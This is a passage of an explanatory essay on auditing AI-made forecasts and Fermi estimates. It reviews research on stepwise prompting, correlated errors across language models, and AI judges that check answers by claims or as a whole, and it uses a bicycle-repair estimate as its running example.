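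In another comparison, the model had to list its evidence, give each item a weight and combine the weights by any method. It almost always started at 50% and added or subtracted the weights. These forecasts were less accurate than AuditForecast's (0.1241 against 0.1151 on Polymarket, where lower is better). They are also harder to audit because nothing supports the 50% starting point, even though every number is visible.

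Just asking a model for a breakdown doesn't seem to make its forecasts more accurate. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models from 2024 the same 100 yes-or-no questions with 37 prompts, and compared each prompt with a plain request for a probability. Asking the models to break the forecast into events worsened the Brier score by 0.007, and asking for a Fermi estimate worsened it by 0.008. Both differences are small compared with the average scores of about 0.21, and could easily be chance.

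The prompt most like AuditForecast told models to start with a prior probability and update it on specific information. It worsened the score by 0.030 (p < 0.001). The models had to produce the prior and the updates in a single reply, without AuditForecast's searches and calculations. Their forecasts were on average 19.9 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain request. Counting overlapping evidence more than once would have this effect, though Schoenegger and colleagues didn't test for it.

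The models' average forecast was 46.0% with the event prompt and 45.3% without it. This is slight evidence against the claim by critics of staged forecasts that breaking an event into stages lowers its estimated probability. But the researchers scored only the final probabilities, so the models may not have multiplied the stages' probabilities.

### Auditing the records

Cao and colleagues had an AI model judge the factors in the stock forecasts after searching the web for what had happened between each forecast and its outcome. It rated 73% of the multipliers as pointing in the right direction and 66% as a reasonable size. The forecasting model overstated a factor's importance much more often than it understated it.

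The model also left out relevant factors. News of a ceasefire involving Iran was a main cause of a stock market rally on April 22, and the model's search summaries often mentioned it, but only about half of that day's stock forecasts included it as a factor. An auditor could have caught this omission before the outcome was known by comparing the search summary with the list of factors.

The 73% is hard to interpret because the AI judge knew how the price had moved, and a price can fall even when there was a sound reason to expect a rise. The official also has to audit a forecast before the outcome is known. Cao and colleagues ran the forecast for each question five times, a test the official could copy. The final probabilities varied little between runs (a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points), but in 14% of the groups of matching factors, the runs disagreed about whether the factor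 made the event more or less likely.

Another published record shows what a reader can learn by redoing the arithmetic. It concerns a baseball game that the Seattle Mariners played against the St. Louis Cardinals. Seattle had won 42.3% of its games and St. Louis 58.3%. The record gives a standard formula for turning these into Seattle's chance of winning:

(0.423 × 0.417) ÷ (0.423 × 0.417 + 0.577 × 0.583) = 0.34

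But the recorded result is 0.47. The model's explanation includes a sensible adjustment of the teams' records towards 50%, because the season had just begun, but not the size of that adjustment. With multipliers of 0.90 for Seattle's poor away record and 1.60 for its better pitcher, the final forecast was 56%. Starting from 34% would have made it 43%, so an adjustment that nobody can check decided which team was the favourite. Seattle won, but one game isn't enough to tell whether the adjustment was right.

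AuditForecast is good evidence that a model can forecast well while recording its factors, but Cao and colleagues didn't test whether outside readers could check those factors and find problems like these. People reviewed the categories into which an AI had sorted the base-probability methods, and AI judges did the rest of the audit.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

An official might ask several AIs to estimate the number of bicycle repairs and trust a figure they agree on. This works only if the AIs make different mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested whether they do, using 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi questions.

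They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1. They then split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its answers share, and the difference between that answer and the model's average. Asking the model again and averaging its answers can remove only the second part. For the median model, the shared part accounted for 90.6% of the variance in the errors.

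If answers share a fraction ρ of their error variance, averaging N of them reduces error as much as averaging N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers. With ρ = 0.906, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged thirty answers, the error fell by a median of 1.7%. It would have fallen by 74% to 79% if the answers had been independent and scattered evenly around the truth.

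Asking different models is better, but their errors still had a correlation of about 0.59. Suppose two AIs are each uncertain by a factor of 3, in the sense used in the bicycle example, and they give the same number of repairs. If their errors were independent and normally distributed on the log scale, combining their answers would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 2.2. With a correlation of 0.59, it would fall only to 2.7.

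Letting the AIs discuss their answers can make agreement more misleading. After copies of a model spent two rounds seeing each other's answers and revising their own, the typical spread of the answers had shrunk by 93%, but the shared error had barely changed. The official would see a near-consensus but have almost no better reason to believe it than before the discussion.

The models also tended to err in the same direction. All 15 overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated quantities above a billion. People in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment also guessed too low on several very large quantities, so the official may not spot the mistake by intuition.

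Combining five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with asking each one repeatedly, but the combination was no better than the best of the five. Fortuna and Bertalanič can't say why models share errors. The models may have learned from similar text, the questions may be misleading, or the answer key may be wrong in places. The key was wrong on four disputed questions whose answers could be checked, and the models had answered them correctly.

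The researchers tested small models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and turned off their extended reasoning. The best model's answers were within half an order of magnitude of the truth only 34% of the time. Today's leading models are far more capable, and their errors may be more or less correlated than those of the small models. Earlier studies that Fortuna and Bertalanič cite found that more capable models had more correlated errors.

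### When the total and the factors come apart

The same study tested whether multiplying a model's factors gives a better answer than the figure it gives directly. Normally, the models had to write their figure before the factors, so they could not have used the written factors to produce it. In another version, the models listed the factors and a calculator multiplied them.

The calculator version did much worse, raising the average error for a mixed group of five models by 0.54 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3.5. The share of answers that were wrong by more than a hundredfold rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that correct arithmetic doesn't help if the factors are wrong, and that the product of several bad factors can be far from any sensible value. MacGregor and Armstrong's condition that the parts must be easier to estimate than the whole seems to apply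 to these models too.

A model's first figure may therefore be more accurate than the product of its factors. If the two differ a lot, the official has reason to doubt at least one of them. It makes sense to ask for the figure and the factors in separate conversations.

A nearly correct total can also come with meaningless factors. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the main set of Fermi questions that Fortuna and Bertalanič used, gives an early example. One question asks how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment, and the reference answer is 85,090. A small language model answered 100,000, which earned 0.98 out of 1 on a scale that measures only closeness to the reference. It had multiplied 10,000 people in the air by "10 stations in Europe". A reader would have needed to see the factors to know that the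 model was close only by luck.

The reference answer's own factors are also questionable. It multiplies 1.27 million people in the air worldwide by 6.7%, roughly Europe's share of the world's land. This assumes that air traffic is spread evenly over land and that nobody is flying over an ocean. European skies are busier than those over Siberia or the Sahara, so the true number may be much higher. Kalyan and colleagues acknowledge that their facts and estimates are not always accurate. Readers can see where this estimate might go wrong only because they published the factors with the answer.

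### AI judges that check the parts or the whole

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared having an AI judge check answers to factual questions piece by piece with having it assess them as a whole. The judge had to decide whether a reference answer fully supported, partly supported or didn't support a candidate answer. In one version, the judge listed the candidate's claims and checked each against the reference. In another, it judged the candidate as a whole. In a third, it listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the candidate included them.

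The best method depended on what was wrong with the answers. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, with 400 answers in each set:

| What the flawed answers were like | Lists the candidate's claims | Judges the whole | Lists the reference's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 97.5% correct | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Half of the answers to an ambiguous question | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
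| Half of a long list of answers | 97.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

Zhang tested four judges. Listing the claims in the candidate answer worked significantly better than judging the answer as a whole for two of them when the fault was a misconception, but significantly worse for all four when the fault was an omission. A judge can confirm every claim in an answer without encountering what the answer leaves out. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers to ambiguous questions when it listed the claims in the candidate answer, but 87% when it listed those in the reference answer.

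An official who checked only the AI's four bicycle factors would miss the hire bicycles in the same way. Listing the reference's claims is like comparing the AI's list of factors with one's own, except that Zhang's judges were given a complete reference and the official has to produce one.

Strict checking for omissions can also reject answers that a person would accept. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers and accepted some that were correct but incomplete. Against these labels, listing the reference's claims became the worst of the three methods, though only by a few answers. An auditor of an estimate must similarly decide which missing factors are large enough to matter.

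*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) found a clearer advantage for checking piece by piece. Its system rewrites a solution as a series of small changes to what has been established so far. Each change must have a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact stated in the problem. Separate AI judges then decide whether the justification covers everything that changed.

The researchers generated 95 proofs with one planted error each and gave them to these judges and to a judge that read the whole proof at once. Both methods used GPT-5.5 with web search.

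| Planted error | Caught step by step | Caught by reading the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Invented citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

The step-by-step judges caught 94.7% of the errors and the other judge caught 83.2% (p = 0.0017). Nearly all of the difference came from hidden premises, which are a kind of omission. Theoria's judges checked the claims in an answer and also the moves from one claim to the next, where a missing premise leaves a gap. Zhang's judge checked only the claims, which may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other.

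The bicycle estimate could have such a gap. Its factors give the number of repairs to residents' own bicycles, but the question was about all repairs in the city's shops. If the AI had to write out the step from residents' repairs to all repairs, it would have to justify assuming that the shops repair no other bicycles. The official, or an AI judge, could then ask about hire bicycles without having to think of the missing factor unprompted.

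Theoria's results leave serious doubt about how often it rejects sound work. Saldivar and Slivinski included 15 sound proofs in the test but don't report how many each method rejected. In a separate test on 185 expert-level questions, the system declined to certify 80 answers, 58 of which were correct. Of the 105 it certified, 91.4% matched the answer key. A judge that assessed whole answers did about as well on its 105 most confident cases, with 92.4% or 93.3% matching, depending on the model.

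The two methods made different mistakes, so combining them helped. Of the 77 answers that both Theoria and one of the whole-answer judges approved, 74 were correct, though requiring both approvals excluded many correct answers. This gives some support for checking both an estimate's factors and its total.

An uncertain estimate doesn't fit Theoria's format well. "Half of the bicycles go to a shop" might not count as a citation, a computation or a fact given in the question. The system would have to reject it or allow educated guesses, and a judge can't easily decide whether a guess is justified. Saldivar and Slivinski suggest adding categories such as measurements and model assumptions for scientific work, but they haven't tested them. They also didn't test errors designed to fool these particular judges, such as a carefully tilted estimate.

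Zhang's judges and Theoria's gave verdicts that no one had to act on. An official who receives an AI's objection to the number of repairs per bicycle still has to decide whether the objection is right. The earlier experiments in which people judged answers with AI debates and other assistance give mixed evidence that people can do this well.
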